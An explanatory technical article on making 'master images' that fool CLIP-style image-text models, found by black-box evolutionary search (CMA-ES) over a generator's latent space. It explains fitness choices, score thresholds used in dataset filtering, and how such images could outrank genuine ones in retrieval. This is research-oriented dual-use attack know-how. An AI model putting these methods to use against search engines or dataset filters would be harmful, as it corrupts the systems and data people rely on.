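# Fooling CLIP-style image-text models by evolutionary search in a generator's latent space

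## How CLIP-style models score images, and what it means to fool them

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. It scores how well an image and a piece of text match. Other developers have since built similar systems. A CLIP-style model is any pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. People use these models to search image collections by description and to remove images with ill-fitting labels from datasets.

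Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* that a single image can outscore genuine pictures on many unrelated texts, even though it looks meaningless or irrelevant to people. One of their methods does not require access to the model's internals. It searches for inputs to an image generator with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better candidates and varies them. The CLIP-style model scores the generated images, and the algorithm uses only those scores to choose the next inputs.

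### The CLIP score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the original CLIP model, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is either a ResNet (a standard convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into a grid of patches and relates them to one another. The text encoder is a Transformer like those in language models. Each encoder ends with a linear projection into a shared space, so an image and a text both become vectors, called embeddings, with the same number of entries (512 in the ViT-B/32 version).

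Write $g(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$ and $f(c)$ for the embedding of a caption $c$, where a caption is any text at all, including a class label or a search query. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$s(x,c) = \frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, they looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and took up to 20,000 pairs for each term. At every training step the encoders processed a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, which yields an $N \times N$ table of scores: 32,768 for true pairs and about 1.07 billion for false ones. For each image $x_i$ the loss is

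$$-\log \frac{e^{\alpha s(x_i,c_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s(x_i,c_j)}}$$

which is small when the image's own caption scores well above the other 32,767. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images in the batch, and the total averages the two. The scale factor $\alpha$ changes during training along with the weights. It started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable without a cap.

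This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 0.2 to every score in the table would leave it unchanged. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on true pairs to reach 1, and well-matched pairs score only about 0.3. When Freiberger and colleagues scored ten famous paintings against ten captions that gave title and painter, the right pairs scored between 0.27 and 0.33 and the wrong ones between 0.03 and 0.20. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative value and generally found scores between roughly 0 and 0.4. The low ceiling is related to the modality gap, a separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy.

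The 0.3 threshold is a rule of thumb. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) chose it by looking at examples, and dropped every pair that scored below it when they assembled the open dataset of 400 million pairs described in *LAION-400M*. The curators of DataComp, a later dataset, instead kept the best-scoring 30% of their pairs. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), that put the cut-off at 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. A score of 0.28 would therefore just miss the top 30% with ViT-B/32 but fall well within it with ViT-L/14.

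The name "CLIP score" can refer to either a raw or a rescaled cosine similarity. Hessel and colleagues' CLIPScore sets negative cosines to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5, so 0.30 becomes 0.75. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out that some papers report the rescaled number and others the raw one. Work on fooling images uses the raw cosine.

On ordinary photographs, the score agrees well with human judgement. For 32,000 test images, Hessel and colleagues compared a true caption with a copy that had one noun phrase swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time.

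### Confidence in classification and in retrieval

A confident match means one thing when a CLIP-style model classifies an image and another when it searches a database.

In classification the image stays fixed and the captions compete for it. The user writes one caption per class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the label, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

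$$P(c_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha s(x,c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha s(x,c_j)}}$$

With $\alpha = 100$, the factor in OpenAI's released code, an image that scores 0.30 on "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 on "a photo of a cat" has scaled scores of 30 and 25. The probability of "dog" is then $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%, which leaves 0.7% for "cat". Scores of 0.10 and 0.05 would give the same percentages, even though neither caption would fit the image. In the usage example for OpenAI's *CLIP* code, the caption "a diagram" gets a probability of 99.3%, with the rest split between "a dog" and "a cat". Working backwards from the probabilities, the CLIP score for "a diagram" is about 0.055 higher than the score for "a dog".

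A caption's probability also depends on how many other captions it is compared with. If the caption at 0.30 is compared with 999 captions at 0.25 instead of one, its probability falls to about 13%. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of how vision-language models value museum pieces, notes that softmax-based measures depend on both the scale factor and the number of captions the user supplies.

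In retrieval, the caption is fixed and the system ranks images by their CLIP scores against it. Schuhmann and colleagues released a search demo of this kind with their dataset, which embeds the query and looks up the nearest image embeddings in a prebuilt index. This ranking doesn't use a softmax over captions, so a high score on one query doesn't lower an image's score on another.

Suppose one image scores 0.33 on each of ten captions. Classification assigns each caption a probability of 10%, the most uncertain result possible. But if each caption is used to search a database where its genuine picture scores at most 0.32, the same image ranks first in all ten searches.

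Two images from the painting experiment come close to this case. Freiberger and colleagues made one with a gradient-based method, and it scores 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten captions, far above every genuine painting. A softmax with $\alpha = 100$ applied to those rounded scores would give no caption more than about 18%. They evolved the other image through an image generator, and it scores 0.38 on the "Mona Lisa" and 0.32 or 0.33 on the other nine captions. A classifier would label it "Mona Lisa" with a probability of about 95%. In retrieval it outranks nine of the ten genuine paintings and ties, to two decimals, with "Las Meninas" at 0.33. The gradient-based image would therefore do more harm to a search engine, even though its classification is less confident.

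SigLIP, a CLIP-style model introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or mismatch, without competition between captions. One image can therefore, in principle, get a high probability for ten captions at once. However, *BiCLIP* (2026) observes that people who classify images with SigLIP typically still apply a softmax over the candidate captions.

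### Fooling images, master images and adversarial examples

A fooling image is an image that a model scores highly for a caption although people do not see in it what the caption describes. A master image is a single fooling image that scores highly for many different captions at once. Freiberger and colleagues make "highly" precise by comparison with genuine matches. Given captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and a genuine image $x_k$ for each, a master image $x^*$ satisfies

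$$s(x^*, c_k) > s(x_k, c_k) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

This is a retrieval criterion. It asks who wins each query, and the image may meet it while a classifier spreads its probability evenly.

The better-known way to fool a vision system is the adversarial example. The attacker usually starts with a natural image that the classifier gets right and changes it slightly until the classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the change can be visible, but the image stays close to the original and people still see the same thing in it. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) treats meaningless images that a network classifies confidently as a second, related type. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014),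 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put such inputs in a "rubbish class", meaning that a person would not assign them to any category in the training set.

An altered photograph of a dog that fools a classifier still has a correct label, but a meaningless image has no correct caption, so a model should give every caption a low score. A softmax over ordinary classes cannot do this because its probabilities must add up to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues write that the usual remedy was to add an extra output for rubbish. CLIP doesn't have this constraint, and an image can score 0.05 on every caption. It is therefore harder to blame the output format when a meaningless image gets a high CLIP score.

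The categories partly overlap. For example, a dog photograph with slightly altered pixels is both an adversarial example and a fooling image if it still shows a dog but scores higher than the real painting for the text "Mona Lisa".

### Generators and access to the model

Freiberger and colleagues' evolutionary method works through a generator, a trained network that turns a vector of numbers into an image, instead of setting pixels directly. The input vector is called a latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. One common kind of generator comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks together. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to turn random vectors into images that the discriminator classifies as real. Another kind is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network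 that learns to compress images into vectors and rebuild them. In both cases, a latent vector usually has far fewer entries than the image has pixel values, and changing one entry can alter the whole image.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's weights to compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker uses only the model's outputs, submitting an image, reading the score and trying again. An evolutionary algorithm suits black-box attacks because it needs only a way to compare candidates. Attackers can train or download their own generator, so access to it isn't a problem.

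### Where the method came from

The term "fooling images" goes back to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They attacked two ordinary classifiers, LeNet trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random and mutates it. The mutated image then replaces the stored image for any class where the classifier gives it a higher probability.

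The evolutionary search used two ways of representing an image. The direct search mutates pixel values independently, with 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image. The indirect search evolves a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. Both worked almost at once against LeNet, with static-like images reaching 99.99% for every digit within 50 generations. The direct search was less effective against AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median probability over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes reached 99% or more. The indirect search brought the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Much of the difference came from how the algorithm represented images, and using a generator takes the indirect approach further.

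Nguyen and colleagues hoped for recognisable pictures but mostly got patterns with a few telltale features of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Many of these patterns also fooled other networks. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet. Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds. It cut the median confidence for the ImageNet network from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

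Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to fake. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have overfitted less on these classes because ImageNet has so many pictures of them. Alternatively, the softmax may have kept confidence low, since an image that scores well as a Japanese spaniel also scores well as a Blenheim spaniel, and the two labels split the probability. This second problem doesn't arise in retrieval, where one image can rank first for both queries.

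Each of these images targeted a single class or, at most, closely related classes. The idea of one image that matches many targets came from fingerprint security. Small sensors on phones read only part of a finger, so a phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. Roy and others had shown that certain partial prints, which they called MasterPrints, match many people by chance, but their synthetic versions were lists of ridge features, not images. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) introduced latent variable evolution to create the images themselves.

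They first trained a GAN on fingerprint images, with latent vectors of 100 numbers. Then they searched that latent space with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, for three days per print. The GAN turned each candidate vector into an image, and a commercial matcher compared the image with 12 partial prints from each person in a training set. The fitness was the number of people with at least one match. They chose an evolutionary method because this count has no gradient to follow. They tested the results on people whose prints were not used in the search. The table gives the share of people matched in the dataset of sensor scans, at three settings of the matcher's false match rate, which is the probability that it accepts two prints from different fingers as a match.

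| False match rate | Earlier method, one MasterPrint | One DeepMasterPrint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.88% | 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 6.60% | 22.50% |
| 1% | 33.40% | 76.67% |

Bontrager and colleagues regard 0.1% as the realistic setting. At that setting, chance alone would match about 1.2% of people if the 12 comparisons per person were independent, so 22.50% is a large effect. At the strictest setting, the evolved print matched 1.11% of people, or four out of 360, a slightly smaller share than its predecessor matched. The prints were much less effective on matchers that had not guided the search. At 0.1%, the print from sensor data matched 2.78% of people on one such system and 3.61% on another, although a print evolved from inked fingerprints matched 23.06% on the first system.

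Part of the success came from the generator itself. Even before any search, its random outputs produced false matches at twice the rate of real prints, apparently because they showed common features more often. The search then moved beyond the latent region used in training, in some cases to values averaging more than three standard deviations outside it. The resulting images were more distorted, but the matcher still found about 20 ridge features in each.

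A DeepMasterPrint still looks like a fingerprint, and a person could not tell whose it is or is not, but a person can easily see when an image does not match a caption. Researchers have since used latent variable evolution against image classifiers, for instance in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025). Freiberger and colleagues applied it to CLIP, using a CLIP-style model instead of the fingerprint matcher and captions instead of people. Their generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, and their search maximized a continuous score instead of a count of matches.

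## The generator: which images the search can reach

A generator turns a latent vector $z$ into an image $G(z)$. Latent variable evolution searches for the $z$ with the highest score $s(G(z), c)$, so it can only return images that some $z$ produces. The generator determines how many numbers the search has to set and what kinds of images those numbers can produce.

### Why the search does not set pixels

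A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values. Freiberger and colleagues consider inputs of this size too large for an evolution strategy to search on its own, so they searched the latent space of the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image system. The autoencoder represents the same image as a 42 × 42 grid with four numbers at each position, or 7,056 numbers in total, which is 48 times fewer. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, the count falls from 150,528 to 3,136.

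The reduction matters because a black-box search gets little information from each image. The search for the painting captions ran for 18,000 iterations with about 31 candidates each, or roughly 558,000 images. That is 79 images per latent number, compared with 1.6 per pixel value if it had searched over pixels directly. CMA-ES also estimates how the coordinates vary together, which requires about 25 million variances and covariances for the 7,056 latent numbers and would require about 57 billion for the 338,688 pixel values.

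Changing the latent numbers also alters the image more coherently than changing pixels at random. Each grid position covers a block of 8 × 8 pixels, and the decoder turns its four numbers into a patch of colour and texture that joins up with the patches around it. Random changes to the 192 pixel values in a block would mostly add static, which did little to fool AlexNet when Nguyen and colleagues searched over pixels directly.

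### A decoder without the diffusion process

In Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model produces the latent grid from random noise and a text prompt, and the decoder turns the grid into pixels. Freiberger and colleagues used only the decoder.

On its own, the decoder works much like the decompression half of an image format such as JPEG and doesn't determine what a picture shows. It turns a compressed photograph into a close copy of the original, and Gaussian noise into texture. Freiberger and colleagues decoded Gaussian noise in this way to make "random noise" images for one of their experiments.

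The search started from a random Gaussian vector, so its first images were textures. The score doesn't reward images for looking like photographs, and the evolved images are grainy, high-contrast patterns in which people recognise nothing. The search raised one image's scores for the ten paintings it targeted, but the image still looks like noise to people and, apparently, by CLIP's measure too. It scores 0.27 on the caption "Random noise image", which was not one of its targets, and an actual noise image scores 0.28.

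This kind of decoder suited the hypothesis behind the attack. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that natural images cannot score much above 0.3 on their own captions, and that an image that beats them on many captions at once must lie outside the range of natural images. If they are right, a generator limited to natural images could not produce the images they were looking for.

### GANs and CLIP-GLaSS

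GANs restrict the search much more. Nvidia's StyleGAN2 takes 512 numbers and, as long as they look like draws from a normal distribution, returns an image of the kind of object it was trained on, such as a face. DeepMind's BigGAN covers the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its input is 128 numbers between −2 and 2, plus 1,000 yes-or-no entries, one for each class.

Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini (2021), in *Generating Images from Caption and Vice Versa*, searched the latent spaces of both GANs for images that match a caption. They wanted to illustrate captions, not to fool CLIP. But their system, CLIP-GLaSS (CLIP-guided Generative Latent Space Search), uses almost the same loop as the later attack, with a genetic algorithm in place of CMA-ES and a GAN in place of the decoder.

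The main difference is that CLIP-GLaSS has a second objective, which is to minimise the GAN discriminator's loss on each image. This loss is low when the discriminator classifies the image as real. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks one candidate above another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. It works towards a set of compromises between the objectives instead of adding them together. BigGAN had no public discriminator, so its searches used only the CLIP score. Each search ran for 500 generations and took five to ten minutes on one graphics card.

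Galatolo and colleagues judged the results by eye. They rated each image low, medium or high for quality, meaning the absence of artefacts, and for relevance, meaning the absence of unexpected elements. The images did well when the caption suited the generator. Three face images got high marks on both measures, except that one had stray blonde hair at the bottom. The car images had visible artefacts, and one lacked the intersection mentioned in its caption. BigGAN's three images were relevant but of medium quality. Galatolo and colleagues rated a few examples from their own system, with no comparison to the scores of real photographs. The examples show that the loop can produce such pictures, but not how often it does.

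Galatolo and colleagues then gave captions to generators that could not depict them. They used generators for faces, cars and churches with three captions: "the face of a blonde girl with glasses", "a blue car in the snow" and "a gothic church in the city". They ran each combination once with the discriminator and once without it. With the church generator and no discriminator, the search for the girl produced a building with two windows that resemble a face with glasses. For the blue car, the face generator produced a man in the snow in a blue sweater, and the church generator produced a church with a blue blob shaped somewhat like a car.

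### From depicting a caption to fooling the model

These pictures fall between illustrations of the prompt and fooling images. The picture of the man in the sweater has the right colour and weather but no car, so it counts as a fooling image if its score is high enough. The windows are harder to classify. Galatolo and colleagues did see a face with glasses in them, so CLIP's score partly matches human perception, but nobody who asked for a blonde girl would accept a picture of a building.

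All these runs used the same CLIP objective, which is close to the one Freiberger and colleagues maximised later. A face generator can raise the score for "girl with glasses" by showing a girl with glasses. The church generator could not produce girls, so the search returned windows instead. The Stable Diffusion decoder can produce textures that raise the score without resembling the caption in any way people notice. The number of captions also matters, since hardly any picture from any generator could depict ten famous paintings at once. Without scores for the windows and for real portraits, it is unknown which would score higher for "blonde girl with glasses".

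The discriminator made the pictures look better. With it, the car and church generators did badly on captions outside their domain, as expected if the search can no longer distort a church into a face. But this constraint only tests whether an image resembles the GAN's training images. An ordinary church that outscored real portraits on the girl caption would pass the test and still be a fooling image. No such church appeared in these few runs, which is weak evidence that none exists.

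CLIP-GLaSS can also search for a caption to match a given photograph. The genetic algorithm chooses 20 tokens (pieces of words) to place in front of "the picture of", the language model GPT-2 continues the text, and CLIP scores the result against the photograph. GPT-2 keeps the caption fluent, much as a GAN keeps a face looking like a face, but the caption can still be false. For one photograph the search produced "the picture of a dog that has a high fatality rate", which Galatolo and colleagues suggest is because the dog was lying on the ground.

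A comparison by Amy Smith and Simon Colton, published in *Evo\* 2021 Late-Breaking Abstracts* (eds. Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar, 2021), supports the idea that the generator shapes the result. They gave the same four prompts, among them "A holographic crucifix", to four public programs that search for images with a high CLIP score by following gradients rather than by evolution. One program uses BigGAN and another uses the decoder of DALL-E, OpenAI's first text-to-image model. The third, Siren, uses a network that maps pixel coordinates to colours, and the fourth represents the image by its spatial frequencies. Each program made three images per prompt, for a total of 48. The frequency-based images were noisy and nearly monochrome, while Siren's had saturated colours and well-formed parts, such as a dragon's head or skulls with eye sockets. BigGAN's images varied most and still fitted the prompts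 well, with DALL-E's decoder close behind.

Smith and Colton found content that obviously related to the prompt in 39 of the 48 images, although only one of the four programs used a GAN. The programs differ in more than their generators, so the comparison can't isolate the generator's effect, but it does rule out a simple rule that GANs produce recognisable pictures and decoders produce fooling images. When the search follows gradients towards a single caption, even a decoder or a bare set of frequencies can produce a recognisable picture.

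### Searching a diffusion model's starting noise

Since then, diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure Gaussian noise and removes the noise over a number of steps, usually guided by a text prompt. If the steps add no further randomness, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image, so the starting noise can serve as the latent vector.

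Searching Stable Diffusion's starting noise instead of the latent grid that the decoder receives does not reduce the number of dimensions, because the two have the same shape. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) searched a space of 65,536 dimensions for SDXL-Lightning. But the search now reaches different images. A random vector passed straight to the decoder gives texture, whereas the denoising steps turn it into a latent grid that decodes to a picture roughly fitting the prompt.

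This holds only while the vector still looks like Gaussian noise. A vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 65{,}536$ that is 256, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so practically all the noise used to train the model lies in a thin shell. Evolution can move a vector out of this shell in a single step. A mutation that adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number raises the expected length to about 286, more than 40 standard deviations too far out. Averaging two unrelated parents shortens the vector to about 181.

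Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, describe how image quality suffers when this happens, and several ways to avoid it:

- A genetic algorithm can swap entries between two noise vectors. The child is then still a set of independent normal numbers.
- The search can evolve a rotation of one fixed noise vector, since a rotation leaves the length unchanged.
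- An evolution strategy can start from one random noise vector and take small steps.

Jajal and colleagues searched the noise space of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of 200 prompts, using 15 search steps of 16 candidates and CLIP as one of several objectives. Their best genetic algorithm reached an average top CLIP score of 38.8 (apparently the cosine multiplied by 100), against 37.1 for the same number of random draws. The median of the final population rose from 32.9 to 36.5. The gains nearly vanished on a version of PixArt-α trained to generate in very few steps, so some noise spaces seem harder to search than others.

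A vector can have the right length without resembling noise. For example, a checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, criticise earlier methods that control only the length, because noise must also lack correlations between neighbouring entries, or the model may produce unrealistic artefacts. Their own method searches with gradients. It splits each gradient into frequencies and rescales these in small blocks so that no frequency dominates, which makes every update resemble noise, although the noise vector itself may still drift away from typical noise. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) instead trains a correction that changes the noise without changing its length, with a penalty for moving away from the Gaussian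 distribution.

These restrictions act as a realism constraint, like the discriminator in CLIP-GLaSS, but they apply to the generator's input instead of its output. Schweiger and colleagues get a similar effect from their search rule, which keeps the best noise vectors found so far, changes a random subset of the entries in each, and adjusts the size of the changes based on recent success. *EvoSearch*, the method in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025), also evolves the half-denoised images between steps, but it scores only finished images.

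The simplest way to stay within the noise distribution is to draw fresh noise each time and keep the best image. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this with the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, using as much compute per prompt as generating 96 images. The average CLIPScore rose from 0.71 to 0.82, which corresponds to cosines of about 0.28 and 0.33. Scores from a separate predictor of visual appeal fell slightly, from 5.79 to 5.68, while a language model's grades on five criteria rose from 84.29 to 86.15 out of 100. Ma and colleagues argue that the selected images remain within the model's learned distribution because the search does not change the model. The grades fit that view, since the higher CLIP scores came with somewhat better pictures overall, unlike the patterns from the bare decoder.

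But the diffusion experiments were also much shorter. Jajal and colleagues generated 240 images per prompt in their main comparison and 800 in their longest runs, compared with about 558,000 for the evolved painting image, so search length may explain part of the difference in results. The task was also easier, because the diffusion model received the same prompt that the image had to match and so already produced roughly what the score rewarded. None of these experiments searched for a master image, which would have to match many unrelated captions using a generator that follows one prompt or none. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) raises the possibility that images from such searches could serve as adversarial examples against the scoring model, and suggests using them to train a more robust one.

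## The search: fitness and evolution strategy

Once the generator and the CLIP-style model are fixed, an evolution strategy can choose which latent vectors to try. It draws a batch of vectors from a Gaussian distribution, scores the images they decode to, and shifts the distribution towards the vectors whose images score better. It needs one number per candidate, the fitness, and no information about the inside of either network. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evolutionary attacks and defences, gives this as a reason to use such methods on deployed models, which may reveal only labels, scores or generated responses.

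### One iteration

In their search for the ten painting captions, Freiberger and colleagues repeated the following steps 18,000 times:

1. Sample about 31 latent vectors of 7,056 numbers each from the current Gaussian.
2. Arrange each vector as the decoder's latent grid and decode it into an image.
3. Score each image on all ten captions, which gives 310 CLIP scores.
4. Reduce each image's ten scores to one fitness value.
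5. Rank the 31 candidates by fitness and update the Gaussian.

The search uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that discards all the candidates after each update and keeps only the parameters of its sampling distribution, so the user has to save the best image separately.

Extra captions add little computation when the attacker runs the model locally. The text embeddings never change during the search, so the attacker computes them once, and each further caption adds one dot product per image. But if the attacker has to pay for every image-caption pair scored, each extra caption raises the total price. The painting search used about 5.6 million of these scores. The longer search against 25 ImageNet classes, with 28 candidates in each of 50,000 iterations, used 1.4 million images and 35 million scores.

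### From many scores to one fitness value

For a single caption $c$, the fitness of a latent vector $z$ is the CLIP score of its image:

$$F(z) = s(G(z), c)$$

For a master image, Freiberger and colleagues take the lowest score over all the captions:

$$F(z) = \min_{k} \; s(G(z), c_k)$$

Freiberger and colleagues chose the minimum score rather than the average to keep the search from settling on an image that fits a few captions very well and the rest badly. Suppose the genuine images for three captions each score 0.27. One candidate scores 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, and another scores 0.28 on all three. The first has the higher mean, 0.30 against 0.28, but loses to the genuine image on the third caption. The second beats the genuine image on all three captions, and ranking by the minimum puts it first, with 0.28 against 0.10.

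This objective explains why the evolved painting image has nearly equal scores on nine of its ten captions. Only raising the lowest score improves the fitness, so the higher score on the "Mona Lisa" caption brings no benefit or penalty.

The minimum does not take into account how hard each caption is to win. "The Scream" scores 0.27 on its own caption and "Las Meninas" scores 0.33, so the evolved image beats one by about 0.06 and only ties with the other. A fitness based on margins would follow the definition of a master image more closely:

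$$F(z) = \min_{k} \; \big[ s(G(z), c_k) - s(x_k, c_k) \big]$$

This version would direct more of the search to "Las Meninas" and less to "The Scream". But it requires knowing how well the genuine images score, which an attacker who plans to upload an image to someone else's database may not know.

Maximising a minimum gets harder as the scores level out. Suppose all ten captions are tied and a small random change is equally likely to raise or lower each score, independently of the others. Only one change in 1,024 would then raise all ten. The real odds are probably better, since ten captions about paintings are similar and their scores should tend to rise together. CMA-ES also copes with the problem because any candidate in the better half of its batch influences the search, even if it scores worse than the current position.

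*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) explains that the algorithm uses only the ranking of the fitness values. Any change to the values that preserves their order therefore leaves the search unchanged. CLIPScore multiplies each cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero, so using it as the fitness would make no difference as long as the cosines are positive.

If a service returns only softmax probabilities over the ten target captions, the lowest probability can't exceed 10%. An image that scores 0.05 on every caption reaches this maximum, and so does one that scores 0.54, so selecting on these probabilities wouldn't favor the better fooling image unless the list also contained captions outside the target set. This kind of black-box attack therefore works best on systems that expose raw scores.

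### Scoring several crops of an image

Some searches score several versions of each image instead of one. Costa, Lourenço and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Generative Adversarial Networks for Text-to-Image Generation with Evolution Strategies*, cut several windows out of each generated image and compared every window with the text. They wanted the comparison to pick up relevant parts of the image more reliably. One simple way to combine such scores is to average them:

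$$F(z) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} s\big(T_j(G(z)), c\big)$$

Each $T_j$ is a small alteration, such as a crop, a shift or a change of scale. The decoder still runs once per candidate, but the image encoder runs $m$ times.

Averaging over crops favours content that keeps its score when the framing changes. Many crops of a fox picture still show all or most of the fox, but a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions may lose its score when a crop moves those pixels relative to the encoder's patches. Averaging should therefore lead the search to content that people can recognise more often.

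An experiment by Freiberger and colleagues supports part of this argument. They blurred one 75 × 75 square at a time across each image and recorded how the score changed. Blurring any part of their master images lowered the painting scores by 0.1 to 0.2, while the scores of real paintings changed less, by amounts that depended on where the blur was. A fall of 0.1 would take the evolved image from 0.33 to 0.23, below every real painting. They conclude that master images are also sensitive to cropping, although the test used blur. The evolved image was less sensitive than the two made with gradients, which they attribute to its grainier, higher-contrast patterns.

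However, an image can keep its score across crops without showing anything recognisable. A texture that repeats across the whole image looks much the same in every crop, so a texture that fools the model in one crop could fool it in all of them. An attacker might even add crops to the many-caption fitness to make a fooling image that survives a search engine's resizing. How far crops push a search towards recognisable pictures probably depends on the generator, because the search can only produce a picture of the subject, rather than a texture, if the generator can depict the subject.

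### How CMA-ES updates its distribution

CMA-ES describes its Gaussian with a mean $m$, a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$. The mean is the current best guess, the step size sets how far from it the candidates fall, and the covariance matrix sets the shape of the cloud. Each iteration samples $\lambda$ candidates:

$$z_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

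At the start $C$ is the identity matrix, so the cloud is round. Hansen's default number of candidates is $\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3 \ln d \rfloor$, where $d$ is the number of latent dimensions. For $d = 7{,}056$ this gives 30, but Freiberger and colleagues rounded to the nearest whole number and got 31. Because $\lambda$ grows logarithmically with $d$, it stays small even in very large spaces. More candidates make the search slower but less likely to stop at a local optimum, and Hansen advises against using fewer than the default.

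**The mean.** The algorithm sorts the candidates by fitness and moves the mean to a weighted average of the better half:

$$m \leftarrow m + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}$$

Here $y_{i:\lambda}$ is the step that led to the $i$-th best candidate, and $\mu$ is half of $\lambda$. The weights add up to 1 and fall with rank. With 30 candidates, the best gets about 21% of the weight, the second 15%, and the fifteenth 0.2%.

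Averaging matters because each candidate's step is almost entirely random. In 7,056 dimensions, a typical candidate lies about $84\sigma$ from the mean, since $\sqrt{7056} = 84$. The random parts of the 15 selected steps mostly cancel, so their average lies only about $29\sigma$ away. If fitness rises steadily in one direction, the average moves about $1.3\sigma$ that way, and the rest of its movement is still noise. Over many iterations, the useful movement accumulates faster because the random movement partly cancels. If the step size stays constant and fitness keeps rising steadily in the same direction, useful movement overtakes random drift after about 500 iterations, well within a run of 18,000.

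**The step size.** The algorithm keeps a running sum of recent moves of the mean, called an evolution path:

$$p_\sigma \leftarrow (1-c_\sigma)\, p_\sigma + a\, C^{-1/2}\, \bar{y}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the weighted average of the selected steps, the same sum that moves the mean. The factor $C^{-1/2}$ removes the effect of the cloud's shape, so that the path has the same expected length in every direction. The constant $a = \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}\, c_\sigma (2-c_\sigma)}$ keeps the path on a fixed scale, and $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i^2$ measures how many candidates effectively contribute to the average, about 8.6 here. If fitness had no influence on the ranking, the path would have the length of a random Gaussian vector, written $E\|\mathcal{N}(0,I)\|$, which is about 84. The algorithm compares the two:

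$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \cdot \exp\left( \frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma} \left( \frac{\|p_\sigma\|}{E\|\mathcal{N}(0,I)\|} - 1 \right) \right)$$

A long path means successive moves point in similar directions, so fewer, larger steps would cover the same distance, and $\sigma$ grows. When the moves cancel out, the path is short and $\sigma$ shrinks. With the default settings for this dimension, $c_\sigma$ is about 0.0015 and the damping factor $d_\sigma$ is close to 1. A path 10% longer than expected raises the step size by 0.015% per iteration, or by 16% if the excess lasts for 1,000 iterations.

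**The covariance matrix.** The shape of the cloud changes through two additions:

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\, C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\mathsf T}$$

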